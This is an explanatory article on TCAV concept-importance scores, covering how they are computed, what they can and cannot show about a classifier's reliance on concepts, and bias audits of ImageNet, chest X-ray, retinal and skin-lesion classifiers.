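# Concept-importance explanations as a check on what classifiers rely on and as a test for learned bias

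## How a concept-importance score is computed and what it can claim

A concept-importance explanation is a number that describes how much a human idea, such as "striped" or "female", matters to the decisions of a trained classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or sentence, to one of several classes. Developers and outside auditors use these numbers to check whether a model bases its decisions on sensible grounds and to find stereotypes it has learned from its training data. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

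### Activations, logits and gradients

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's list. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classifies chest X-rays. Its second-to-last layer produces 1,024 activations for each scan, and the final layer multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, the raw score for a class, which a fixed function then turns into a probability. None of the 1,024 activations has a label such as "enlarged heart" or "woman", so they do not directly show what a diagnosis was based on.

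A gradient lists how fast a logit changes when each activation in a layer increases slightly while the others stay fixed. If a layer has two activations and the gradient is (2, −1), adding 0.01 to the first raises the logit by about 0.02, and adding 0.01 to the second lowers it by about 0.01.

The older way of explaining an image classification takes this gradient with respect to the pixels. This produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most to the classification of one image. The map can help show which part of the image mattered, but it doesn't identify which property mattered, such as race, gender or texture. If the highlighted patch covers a face, the classifier may be responding to gender, age, skin colour, a smile, or the mere presence of a person. In a photograph of a zebra, the stripes, the animal's outline and its black-and-white colouring all occupy the same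 pixels.

Race in medical images makes the problem worse, because there may be no patch that shows it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues, found that networks detect patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, and that obvious candidates such as body-mass index do not explain this ability. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* reports that the features networks learn for detecting race involve all regions of the image.

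Kim and colleagues also object that a saliency map describes only one picture, so a person has to look through many maps to reach a conclusion about a whole class, and that the user cannot choose which concept a map is about. Some maps also depend very little on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describes a check in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, still show the outline of the object after this change, although other methods pass the check.

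### From example images to a score

TCAV lets the auditor choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, the auditor first collects images of striped things of any kind and a second set of random images. The striped images need not come from the network's training data, and the network need not have a class called "striped". In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine.

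Next the auditor picks a layer, runs both sets of images through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. Each image is now a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A separate linear classifier then learns to divide the striped points from the random points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Moving an image's activations along the CAV makes them more like those of striped images.

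The remaining steps concern the class. For each zebra image, the auditor calculates how fast the zebra logit changes when the image's activations move a tiny distance along the CAV. This rate is the concept sensitivity. Kim and colleagues define it as a directional derivative. Let $a$ stand for the activations of one image at the chosen layer, $g$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit, and $v$ for the CAV. The sensitivity $s$ of that image is then:

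$$s = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{g(a + t v) - g(a)}{t} = \nabla g(a) \cdot v$$

The right-hand side makes the calculation cheap. It is the gradient of the logit multiplied by the CAV, number by number, and summed. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive. For a class with $n$ inputs, whose sensitivities are $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } s_i > 0}{n}$$

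The procedure does not retrain or alter the network. A linear classifier finds some direction even for a meaningless set of images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. Their official software reports the mean over these runs, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025).

### A worked example

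Suppose a layer has two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The auditor has four zebra images, with the following gradients of the zebra logit.

| Image | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) | 0.4 | yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.2 | no |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.7 | yes |
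| D | (3, −2) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. This means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit, by any amount, for three of the four zebra images. It does not mean that stripes make up 75% of the decision.

The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so it would still be 0.75 if the sensitivity of image C were 7 instead of 0.7. It would also be 0.75 if the sensitivity of image B were −2 instead of −0.2, even though the average over the four images would fall from 0.275 to −0.175, meaning that stripes would lower the logit on average. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret, and noted that one could use a measure that keeps the magnitudes. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, keeps them by using the raw sensitivity.

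Counting signs also means that a small change in the CAV can make the score jump when a sensitivity is close to zero. If a different draw of random images turned the CAV by about seven degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), image D would change sign and the score would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smooth alternative, in which a sensitivity near zero adds about one half to the count instead of zero or one. With the steepness parameter α set to 1, the four images above give a score of 0.60, which better describes four rather weak effects.

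Schnoor and colleagues read values near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept, values near 0 as mostly negative and values near 0.5 as neutral. But if a logit did not depend on the concept's direction at all, every sensitivity would be exactly zero, none would count as positive, and the score would be 0 rather than 0.5. In practice the CAV is an estimate, and its error makes each sensitivity positive or negative, which gives a score of 0.5 on average over many runs. A single run can still land far from 0.5. At the second-to-last layer it always does, because the logit there is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is therefore the same for every image, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and any one run yields either 0 or 1.

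### Comparing one concept with another

Random images can be the wrong contrast when concepts are related. A CAV for "brown hair" and a CAV for "black hair", each trained against random images, will point in similar directions because both sets of examples show people with hair. Relative TCAV removes what the two concepts share by training the linear classifier to separate the examples of one from the examples of the other. The auditor then uses the resulting direction in the same two formulas. With several related concepts, the classifier separates each one from the pooled examples of the rest, for instance stripes from dots and meshes together. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

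A relative score compares two concepts, and swapping them reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity. If "female against male" scores 0.75 for some class, "male against female" must score 0.25, leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero. If a classifier's "apron" logit rises whenever any person is in the picture, "female" and "male" could both score close to 1 against random images. They cannot both score close to 1 against each other, and one of them will look as if it counted against the class. Anyone who quotes a score for "female" therefore needs to say what "female" was compared with.

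### Confirmation and the exposure of bias

Auditors use these scores to confirm that a model is sensitive to a concept that is a proper basis for the class, according to experts or common sense. For example, Kim and colleagues obtained high scores for stripes in the zebra class. Auditors also use the scores to expose bias, as when the same researchers found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron".

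The calculation is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to tell them apart by judging which concepts belong to the class. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish cues that cause the label from spurious cues, which merely accompany it in the training data. In a system that recognises cars, the body of the car is a proper cue and a motorway in the background is a spurious one, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from relying on the motorway. The judgement is easy for cars but much harder for a patient's age in the diagnosis of an eye disease, where age may be a crude stand-in for the disease or a real part of how it presents.

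An auditor also has to judge how much a high score proves. From weakest to strongest, the auditor might claim that the model encodes a concept, that its output is sensitive to changes along the concept's direction, that it relies on the concept, or that this reliance wrongs or harms people. A TCAV score is direct evidence only for the claim about sensitivity.

### Encoding without sensitivity

A model encodes a concept if someone can read the concept off its activations, even if the model doesn't use it. Similarly, a cashier may remember the colour of every customer's coat but charge everyone the same price. The linear classifier inside TCAV already tests for encoding. If it can tell new concept images from random ones, the layer encodes the concept.

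A network can encode a property without using it in a decision. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with objects that differ in colour and shape, where both properties depend on the same two features. Suppose the colour logit is the sum of two activations, and shape can be read from their difference. The gradient of the colour logit is then (1, 1), and the shape direction is (1, −1), up to scaling. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the colour decision does not react to shape, even though shape can be read perfectly from this layer.

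Early experiments showed the same thing in trained models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A separate small classifier still recovered the tense of new sentences from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model was trained on mixed tenses, the accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations that the models started with.

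Glocker and colleagues ran a comparable test on race. They froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, gave it a new final layer, and trained only that layer to predict race. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new layer reached 0.78 to 0.80, but this does little to show that the disease model had learned to recognise race, because a network trained only on everyday photographs reached 0.77 to 0.79 in the same test. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. The test mostly measures how much information about race the X-rays contain, and does not show whether or how the disease model uses that information.

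Recent work measures the size of this gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a linear classifier that reads a safety-relevant concept from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. It splits the activations into separate features and switches groups of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the classifier and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Switching off equally large groups that mattered only to the classifier flipped it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that classifiers of this kind pick up directions that predict a concept well but have little effect on what the model does later.

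Stronger encoding also doesn't reliably mean stronger use. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) compared networks that supply features for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the features, retrained a simple disease classifier on the rest, and recorded the loss in AUC. On the PAPILA dataset, DINOv2 encoded much less about age than RETFound but lost more AUC (0.090 against 0.057). On another dataset, DINOv2 lost the least of all the networks tested.

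Encoding still gives an auditor some reason to look further. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models encode age, race and sex across several kinds of medical image, and that this encoding is linked to unequal performance across groups. The link does not establish that the disease prediction is sensitive to the encoded concept.

A negative result also does not show that a concept is absent, because TCAV finds concepts with a linear classifier. When Sharma removed age from the features until no linear classifier could detect it, a small neural network still could, in one case almost as well as before the removal (an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.722).

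### Sensitivity without reliance

A model relies on a concept if changing the concept in the input, with all else fixed, changes the output. TCAV instead moves the activations by an infinitely small amount, in a direction defined by whichever example images the auditor used.

House prices offer a parallel. Houses with swimming pools tend to be larger and in more expensive districts. Making a house more like them in every respect would therefore raise an estate agent's valuation, but it does not follow that adding a pool to a particular terraced house would change its valuation.

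The same can happen in a classifier. Suppose a model has two activations, one recording whether the person in a photograph is a woman and the other whether the photograph shows a kitchen, and its "apron" logit is three times the kitchen activation. This model ignores gender. But if the auditor's pictures of women come mostly from kitchens and the random pictures do not, the linear classifier may return (0.6, 0.8) as the CAV for "female", a mixture of woman and kitchen. The gradient is (0, 3) for every image, so each sensitivity is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. "Female" therefore receives the maximum score of 1, even though replacing the woman with a man in the same kitchen would not change the logit.

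This is confounding, which happens when two concepts occur together in the data and the auditor mistakes the effect of one for the effect of the other. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists this entanglement as a known property of CAVs. Other features that tend to accompany the concept in the images can also change the vector's direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the widely used kind of CAV may produce arbitrary scores for a model that is insensitive to a concept, when the expected score is 0.5.

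The score can also miss a concept the model relies on. Suppose a concept strongly raises the logit for half of a class's images and strongly lowers it for the other half. The score is 0.5, the neutral value, even though the model depends on the concept for every image. To establish reliance, an auditor has to change the concept itself and observe the output. The causal concept effect applies this idea by measuring the average change in output when the concept is switched on or off and everything else stays the same.

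A TCAV score establishes that a model's output responds to a direction, but as the kitchen example shows, that direction may not represent the concept alone. Schnoor and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they present TCAV as an answer to whether a model uses a concept for its prediction.

### Reliance without harm

A pharmacist asks a customer's age before recommending a dose because advice that ignored age would be worse. Medical classifiers can also do better by using demographic information. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) accepts that some demographic differences reflect real biology, which a model should take into account. Glocker and colleagues point to fairness research in which a model has to use group membership to treat the groups fairly.

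Whether a model's reliance on a concept is legitimate is partly an empirical question, and Sharma's study shows one way to approach it. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A model that loses accuracy without age information might have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or it might have lost part of the true signal of the disease. Sharma separated these possibilities by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within such pairs, so a model should gain nothing from using them as a shortcut but should still benefit from true signs of the disease.

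Before the pairing, removing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease that Sharma tested, including three chest X-ray models for each of two conditions. After the pairing, no loss exceeded 0.005 AUC, the smallest difference the test can resolve, and Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the earlier losses. Such shortcuts can harm healthy older people. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to patients who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest, although the sign of glaucoma that doctors measure at the optic disc was similar in both groups. Twenty eyes is a small sample, but it illustrates how a shortcut based on age would lead to unnecessary referrals concentrated among older patients.

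In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased sex, race and age from the features of chest X-ray models. The rates at which the models called sick patients healthy then differed less between age groups, so the erased information had been contributing to the inequality.

A model can also harm people without relying on the concept at all. Glocker and colleagues found that their disease models were worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients on one of their two datasets, even after balancing the test data for age and disease prevalence. They found no strong evidence that the models used race. They name scarce training data and wrong diagnoses in the training labels as possible causes, and either could affect a model while its concept score for race stayed at the neutral value.

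## Audits of widely used image classifiers

In the 2018 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two publicly available image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Google researchers developed both networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. The 1,000 classes in the training set are almost all animals and objects, such as "zebra", "apron" and "ping-pong ball". The labels don't include the gender or race of the people in the pictures, but a network can still learn that particular people, or parts of people, tend to appear with particular objects. Two earlier studies had found signs of this, and Kim and colleagues wanted to measure it.

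### The dumbbell with an arm attached

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described a way to draw what a classifier has learned about a class. They started with an image of random noise and gradually changed it so that the network rated it more and more like the chosen class. This worked poorly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural photographs. The technique became known as DeepDream.

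The resulting pictures for the class "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a weightlifter's arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network's training images might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

This method can reveal the arms without anyone having to think of them beforehand. However, it produces a picture rather than a measurement, and it exaggerates the importance of features because it adds anything that raises the dumbbell logit, even slightly. The arm in the picture therefore doesn't show that the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on a rack.

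### Stock and Cisse's search for racial bias

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, looked for racial bias in ResNet-101, another network trained on ImageNet. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer. They altered each image in small steps, each shifting the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's error. If the network still classified an image correctly after ten steps, they called it a prototype of its class. If the answer changed after a single step, they called the image a criticism, meaning it fits poorly with what the network has learned about the class.

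To check that such images represent a class well, they showed people six images from each of six classes and asked them to assign another image to the right class. People chose correctly 57% of the time with a mixture of prototypes and criticisms, slightly more often than the 50% with randomly chosen images.

Stock and Cisse then inspected some of the prototypes and criticisms for the class "basketball" and counted the people in them.

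| Basketball images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The images that the network classified most securely were unbalanced, even though the training images were balanced. These percentages alone do not show that the network relied on skin colour. For example, if the photographs of Black players came more often from professional games, the network might be responding to the jerseys or the court.

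Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. This is closer to a test of reliance than anything in the TCAV audit, because it shows the output changing with the input. But the photographs were found rather than edited, so each pair also differed in pose, lighting and background. The evidence is also a set of example pairs, not an error rate over a large sample.

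They also found that the jersey and the player's skin mattered most in the classification of one basketball picture. They left the cause open but hypothesized that Black people may appear more often in the basketball class than in other classes, even if the class itself is balanced. This could explain the result. Suppose 53% of basketball photographs contain a Black person but only 5% of all other photographs do. Seeing a Black person then raises the odds of "basketball" about tenfold, so training a network for accuracy encourages it to use that cue. Balancing only the basketball pictures would not remove this association.

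The ping-pong finding is only a remark at the end of this analysis. Stock and Cisse write that the network very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball" and often labeled pictures of street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light". They expected many other biases of this kind and considered race merely one that people can easily spot.

### What the TCAV audit found

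Kim and colleagues took their concept images from ImageNet, Broden (a collection labelled with colours, textures and objects), Labeled Faces in the Wild (a collection of face photographs) and an image search engine. In a 2017 draft, they report using 30 to 500 pictures per concept. They tested GoogLeNet at its nine main blocks of layers, from "mixed3a" near the input to "mixed5b" near the output, and at the logits. In Inception V3, they tested only the last three blocks. They scored each concept relative to a few others.

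| Class | Concept found important | How Kim and colleagues used the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red | Confirmation |
| Zebra | Striped (against dotted and zigzagged) | Confirmation |
| Dogsled | Siberian husky | Confirmation |
| Apron | Female | Suspected bias |
| Rugby ball | A race concept | Suspected bias |
| Ping-pong ball | A race concept (out of East Asian, African, Caucasian and Latino) | Support for Stock and Cisse |
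| Dumbbell | Arms | Support for the DeepDream picture |

Kim and colleagues ran similar comparisons of textures for golf balls and cucumbers, and of three kinds of tie for the class "suit". The paper's charts show the scores as bars without printed values. In the slides for their conference talk, they give one score, 0.9 for stripes in the zebra class, but do not say which layer it came from.

Some results failed the significance test over repeated runs, and the charts mark them with asterisks. One was a high score for "dotted" for zebras at GoogLeNet's block mixed4a. With that result removed, "striped" was the most important concept in all the remaining zebra results. The test helps rule out CAVs that point in a more or less random direction, but it does not catch a CAV that consistently points towards the wrong thing, as the "female" CAV did in the earlier kitchen example.

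The confirmations are a reasonable check on the method, since an audit that found stripes irrelevant to zebras would have little credibility. The dogsled result is weaker than it looks, however, because the networks were explicitly trained to recognise huskies. Kim and colleagues write that none of their concepts was among the networks' class labels, but "Siberian husky" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and so are the three kinds of tie. The result therefore doesn't show that TCAV can find a concept that had no label in the training data, as an audit for gender or race must.

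The support for the earlier findings also varies in strength. For dumbbells, the auditors found that arms mattered more than the alternatives. This agrees with the DeepDream picture, and the two methods are different enough that the agreement is some evidence for the finding.

Kim and colleagues write only that the ping-pong ball class is associated with "a particular race", presumably East Asian, since Stock and Cisse's remark was about Asian people dressed in red. The remark could also fit a network that responded mainly to red sports shirts, but the chart for ping-pong balls compares four races and no clothing. To tell the difference, Kim and colleagues would have needed to test "red" alongside the race concepts, as they did for fire engines.

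The result also extends Stock and Cisse's earlier one, which came from ResNet-101. A similar association in GoogLeNet would suggest that the source is the photographs rather than the design of one network.

No earlier finding supports the rugby result, and its meaning is less certain. Rugby is much more common in some countries than in others, so a race concept could be a proxy for where the pictures were taken. Kim and colleagues seem to have considered something similar, since their slides label one of the results "Geographical bias?"

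### What the layers were taken to show

A concept's score can differ from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues report that the race concept gave a stronger signal for the ping-pong ball class in layers closer to the output, while stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers. They interpret scores near the output as a sign of more direct influence on the prediction.

This fits a common view of image networks, in which early layers detect simple features such as edges and textures and later layers combine them into objects and people. Kim and colleagues found further support for this view when they tested the linear classifiers that produce the CAVs on pictures not used in training. The classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers.

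The accuracy results are easier to interpret than the pattern in the scores. In both networks, only an averaging step and a weighted sum follow the last block, so each run there gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, as at the second-to-last layer described earlier. After averaging over many runs, a score near 1 means that nearly all of the CAVs pointed in a direction that raises the logit, whether by a large or tiny amount. A race concept with a small but consistent effect could score 0.7 in the middle of the network and 1 at the end without becoming any more important.

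The calculation is even simpler at GoogLeNet's logit layer. The activations there are the class scores themselves, so the gradient of the ping-pong logit is 1 for its own entry and 0 for all the others. The sensitivity is therefore just the CAV's entry for "ping-pong ball", which is positive if a higher ping-pong score makes the linear classifier more likely to assign a photograph to the race concept. The result at this layer depends on how the network responds to the auditor's photographs of faces, and the pictures of ping-pong balls don't affect it.

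### Sorting pictures to check the concept examples

A CAV also depends on the pictures that define the concept, and those can contain stereotypes of their own. Kim and colleagues suggest a simple check. The auditor takes a set of new pictures, runs them through the network up to the chosen layer, and ranks them by how closely their activations $a$ line up with the CAV $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

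This is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The auditor then looks at the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures.

Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on ImageNet pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, the pattern of a business suit or tie. They also sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", and the top three showed women wearing neckties. The CEO vector evidently encoded the clothes in the example pictures along with, or instead of, anything to do with running a company. If such a vector produced a high score for some class, an auditor might report that the class is associated with business leaders when it is associated with suits.

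In the paper's appendix, the auditors also ranked pictures of CEOs, bosses, doctors, head nurses and "model women" by their similarity to "suit" or "lab coat". This shows which members of a group the network places closest to a type of clothing.

Sorting is easy and needs no extra labels, but the findings depend on which pictures the auditor sorts. An auditor who sorts striped patterns can learn that the CEO vector contains pinstripes, but not whether it also contains maleness, because the patterns have no gender. To test for maleness, the auditor would need pictures of men and women in similar clothes, and would have to suspect the problem first.

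### Weaknesses in the design

Kim and colleagues did not alter the photographs, for instance by replacing the women in apron pictures with men. They also did not compare how often the networks recognise an apron on a man and on a woman. That comparison would have needed only labelled photographs, and it would have shown whether the association between women and aprons causes errors.

The 2017 draft notes that someone could sometimes answer a question about stripes more directly by retouching photographs, "with tedious effort", but recommends CAVs as faster and more general. The draft also uses a different score, computed by adding the whole CAV to an image's activations, or subtracting it, then running the rest of the network and counting how often the probability of the class rises or falls. It describes the result as a possible counterfactual, "x with more of concept C". A full step can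 reveal effects that an infinitely small one misses, but it still moves the activations along the auditor's vector without changing the picture.

A second weakness is specific to the race results. With relative scores, some race will almost always come out on top. Suppose, for simplicity, that the CAV for each of four races is the average activation $m_i$ of that race's pictures minus the average of the other three (rescaling it to length 1 would not change any signs):

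$$v_i = m_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} m_j$$

Each $m_i$ enters the sum of the four vectors once with weight 1 and three times with weight −1/3, so the sum is zero. For any image with gradient $g$, the four sensitivities must then also sum to zero:

$$g \cdot v_1 + g \cdot v_2 + g \cdot v_3 + g \cdot v_4 = 0$$

For both ping-pong balls and teapots, at least one race has a positive sensitivity and at least one has a negative one, unless all four sensitivities are exactly zero.

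The differences behind such a ranking can be very small. Suppose the products $g \cdot m_i$ for the four races are 2.10, 1.98, 1.97 and 1.95 for every image in the class. The sensitivities are then about 0.13, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.07, so the first race scores 1 and the others score 0. This is the largest possible gap in scores, although the products differ by at most 0.15 on a quantity of about 2. The linear classifiers in TCAV do not produce vectors that cancel exactly, but the same problem arises because each one has to separate one race from the rest. A relative score can rank races, but auditors need a separate measurement to establish whether the difference is large enough to matter.

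The choice of classes and concepts also limits what the audit can establish. Kim and colleagues say the results confirmed their suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender and race. Testing suspicions is a sensible way to begin, but results for a handful of chosen pairs from 1,000 classes do not show how common such associations are or whether "apron" is an unusual case.

GoogLeNet and Inception V3 were public research models, and nobody was denied a job because of a learned association such as the one between aprons and women. The findings could still matter in practice, since Stock and Cisse note that developers routinely reuse networks trained on ImageNet as the starting point for other systems. Someone would have to audit each new system to find out whether an association survives that reuse.

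### Audits since 2025

GoogLeNet is still a common test subject. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a quicker way to compute CAVs. It compares the resulting TCAV scores for various GoogLeNet layers with scores from the original kind of linear classifier, and the two methods give consistent explanations. This is evidence that the choice of method matters little in those examples, but getting the same score faster doesn't make a suspected bias any more likely to be real.

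Other researchers have taken concept audits beyond photographs. *Beyond Genre* (2025) uses CAVs to look for demographic associations in the numerical representations that music models produce. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) trains 50 CAVs for each of three public language models from the Gemma and Llama families. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses tasks closer to decisions that affect people, such as credit scoring, university admissions and criminal convictions. These are test tasks that researchers assembled from lists of attributes, such as an applicant's grades, first name and number of recommendation letters, not the systems of an actual bank, university or court.

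A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no concept audit of a deployed classifier. The closest was *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026), a study of automatic graders for spoken English. Such graders increasingly mark tests that people take for immigration or employment. The study used recordings from a real business English exam, with human examiners' marks from 0 to 6 and each speaker's gender, age and first language.

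Labroo and colleagues examined two graders, one that takes only transcripts as input and one that also takes the audio. The graders output a mark rather than a class, so the researchers replaced the TCAV score with a measure of the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the mark. A value of 1 is neutral, a value below 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the mark, and a value above 1 means that doing so lowers it.

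In the grader with audio, a linear classifier could identify the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy at one layer, but the measure there was 1.02, so the mark hardly responded to gender. The transcript grader gave a much stronger result for Dutch speakers, 0.52 near the output. This may not be favouritism, because human examiners had also given Dutch speakers marks that were 0.82 points higher on average, and the vector may largely represent good English. The same grader appeared slightly biased against women, with a value of 1.11, although the examiners had given men and women equal marks. However, the linear classifier behind that CAV was right only 51.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its vector for "female" is therefore poor, and the result is weak evidence of bias in either direction.

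Labroo and colleagues also tested research models rather than the system that marks candidates' exams. They fine-tuned one type of grader themselves and obtained the other from a student project at Cambridge.

Readers may therefore want to check what an author means by a "deployed" model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method for auditing a "frozen classifier", one whose weights stay fixed during the audit. A product in service may well meet that condition, but so does any downloaded network on a researcher's computer. An audit of a model in service would also have to use the running version, real users' inputs, and the threshold or human review that turns the model's output into a decision.

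Companies may carry out such audits without publishing them. Outsiders usually can't audit a company's classifier themselves, because TCAV requires the network's activations and gradients, and a commercial service normally gives users only the output.

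## Audits of medical and abuse-detection classifiers

Auditors of medical and abuse-detection classifiers can compare concept scores with a standard from outside the audit. Doctors have written criteria for grading an eye disease or judging a mole, and researchers have published test sentences labeled as hateful or not. By comparison, there is no agreed list of what a classifier should rely on when it labels a picture "apron". When the scores don't match the standard, the classifier, the scores or the standard could be wrong.

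### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a classifier that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness without treatment. The grades run from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the grade on a set of signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different levels. Kim and colleagues computed scores for these signs and discussed them with a doctor.

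At level 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should. So did HMA (haemorrhages and microaneurysms), which is more typical of level 2. The classifier also often graded level-1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

A score that matches an error pattern is stronger evidence than a score alone because the two come from different data. The score depends on the auditor's example pictures, the CAV and the gradient, while the error pattern comes from comparing the model's grades with the doctors' grades. If the HMA score came only from badly chosen pictures, we would have no particular reason to expect the model to confuse level 1 with level 2.

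Suppose an auditor thinks the score is as likely to be an artefact as to reflect a real weakness, and that a model with the weakness would have an 80% chance of overgrading mild cases, compared with 20% for a model without it. Observing the overgrading then raises the odds of a real weakness from 1:1 to 4:1. Recomputing the score with the same pictures could not raise the odds this way, because any mistake in the pictures would affect the new score too. The overgrading is also evidence that something is going wrong for patients, which the score alone is not.

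However, the score matches the error less closely than it seems to. A high score at level 1 means more HMA raises the level-1 logit. Taken alone, that would make the model grade some level-2 eyes as level 1, the opposite of the error Kim and colleagues describe. For HMA to cause overgrading, it has to raise the level-2 logit by even more. For example, if a small step towards HMA raises the level-1 logit by 0.2 and the level-2 logit by 0.5, the grade moves towards level 2. Swapping the two numbers moves the grade towards level 1, but the level-1 score is equally high in both cases.

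Kim and colleagues did not report how the two logits compare. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model separates the signs of levels 1 and 2 poorly, but not the claim that the weight of HMA at level 1 causes the overgrading. The doctor's remedy could increase overgrading, since lowering the level-1 logit for eyes with HMA would push more of them into level 2. A simple further check would have been whether the overgraded mild eyes lie further along the HMA vector than the correctly graded ones.

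### Skin lesions

Dermatologists judge moles partly by named patterns seen through a magnifying instrument. A regular grid of brown lines, the "typical pigment network", suggests an ordinary mole, or naevus. An irregular grid or a bluish haze, the "blue-whitish veil", suggests melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) used such patterns as concepts to audit a network from the University of Campinas. The network classifies lesions as naevi, melanomas or seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). The concept images came from two collections, of 823 and 200 images, in which experts had recorded the patterns. The team trained 20 CAVs for each concept.

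The scores for naevi and melanomas agreed with the medical literature. For example, a typical pigment network and regular dots counted towards "naevus", while an irregular pigment network, irregular dots and a veil counted against it. The effects were reversed for "melanoma". Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the classifier uses disease-related concepts correctly.

However, most of the melanoma signs also counted towards seborrheic keratosis. Lucieri and colleagues cite a clinical study that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in these growths, so the classifier may have learned a real association.

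The choice of concept pictures could also explain the scores of all three classes. The pictures showed only naevi and melanomas, and melanoma signs are more common in melanomas. A linear classifier that separates pictures with a veil from pictures without one will therefore partly separate melanomas from naevi. If every CAV has a large component in the direction from naevus to melanoma, all the melanoma signs will count towards "melanoma" and against "naevus", even if the network ignores some of them. They may also count towards seborrheic keratosis, because moving away from "naevus" can raise both of the other logits. Lucieri and colleagues could have tested this by comparing pictures with and without a veil within the same diagnosis.

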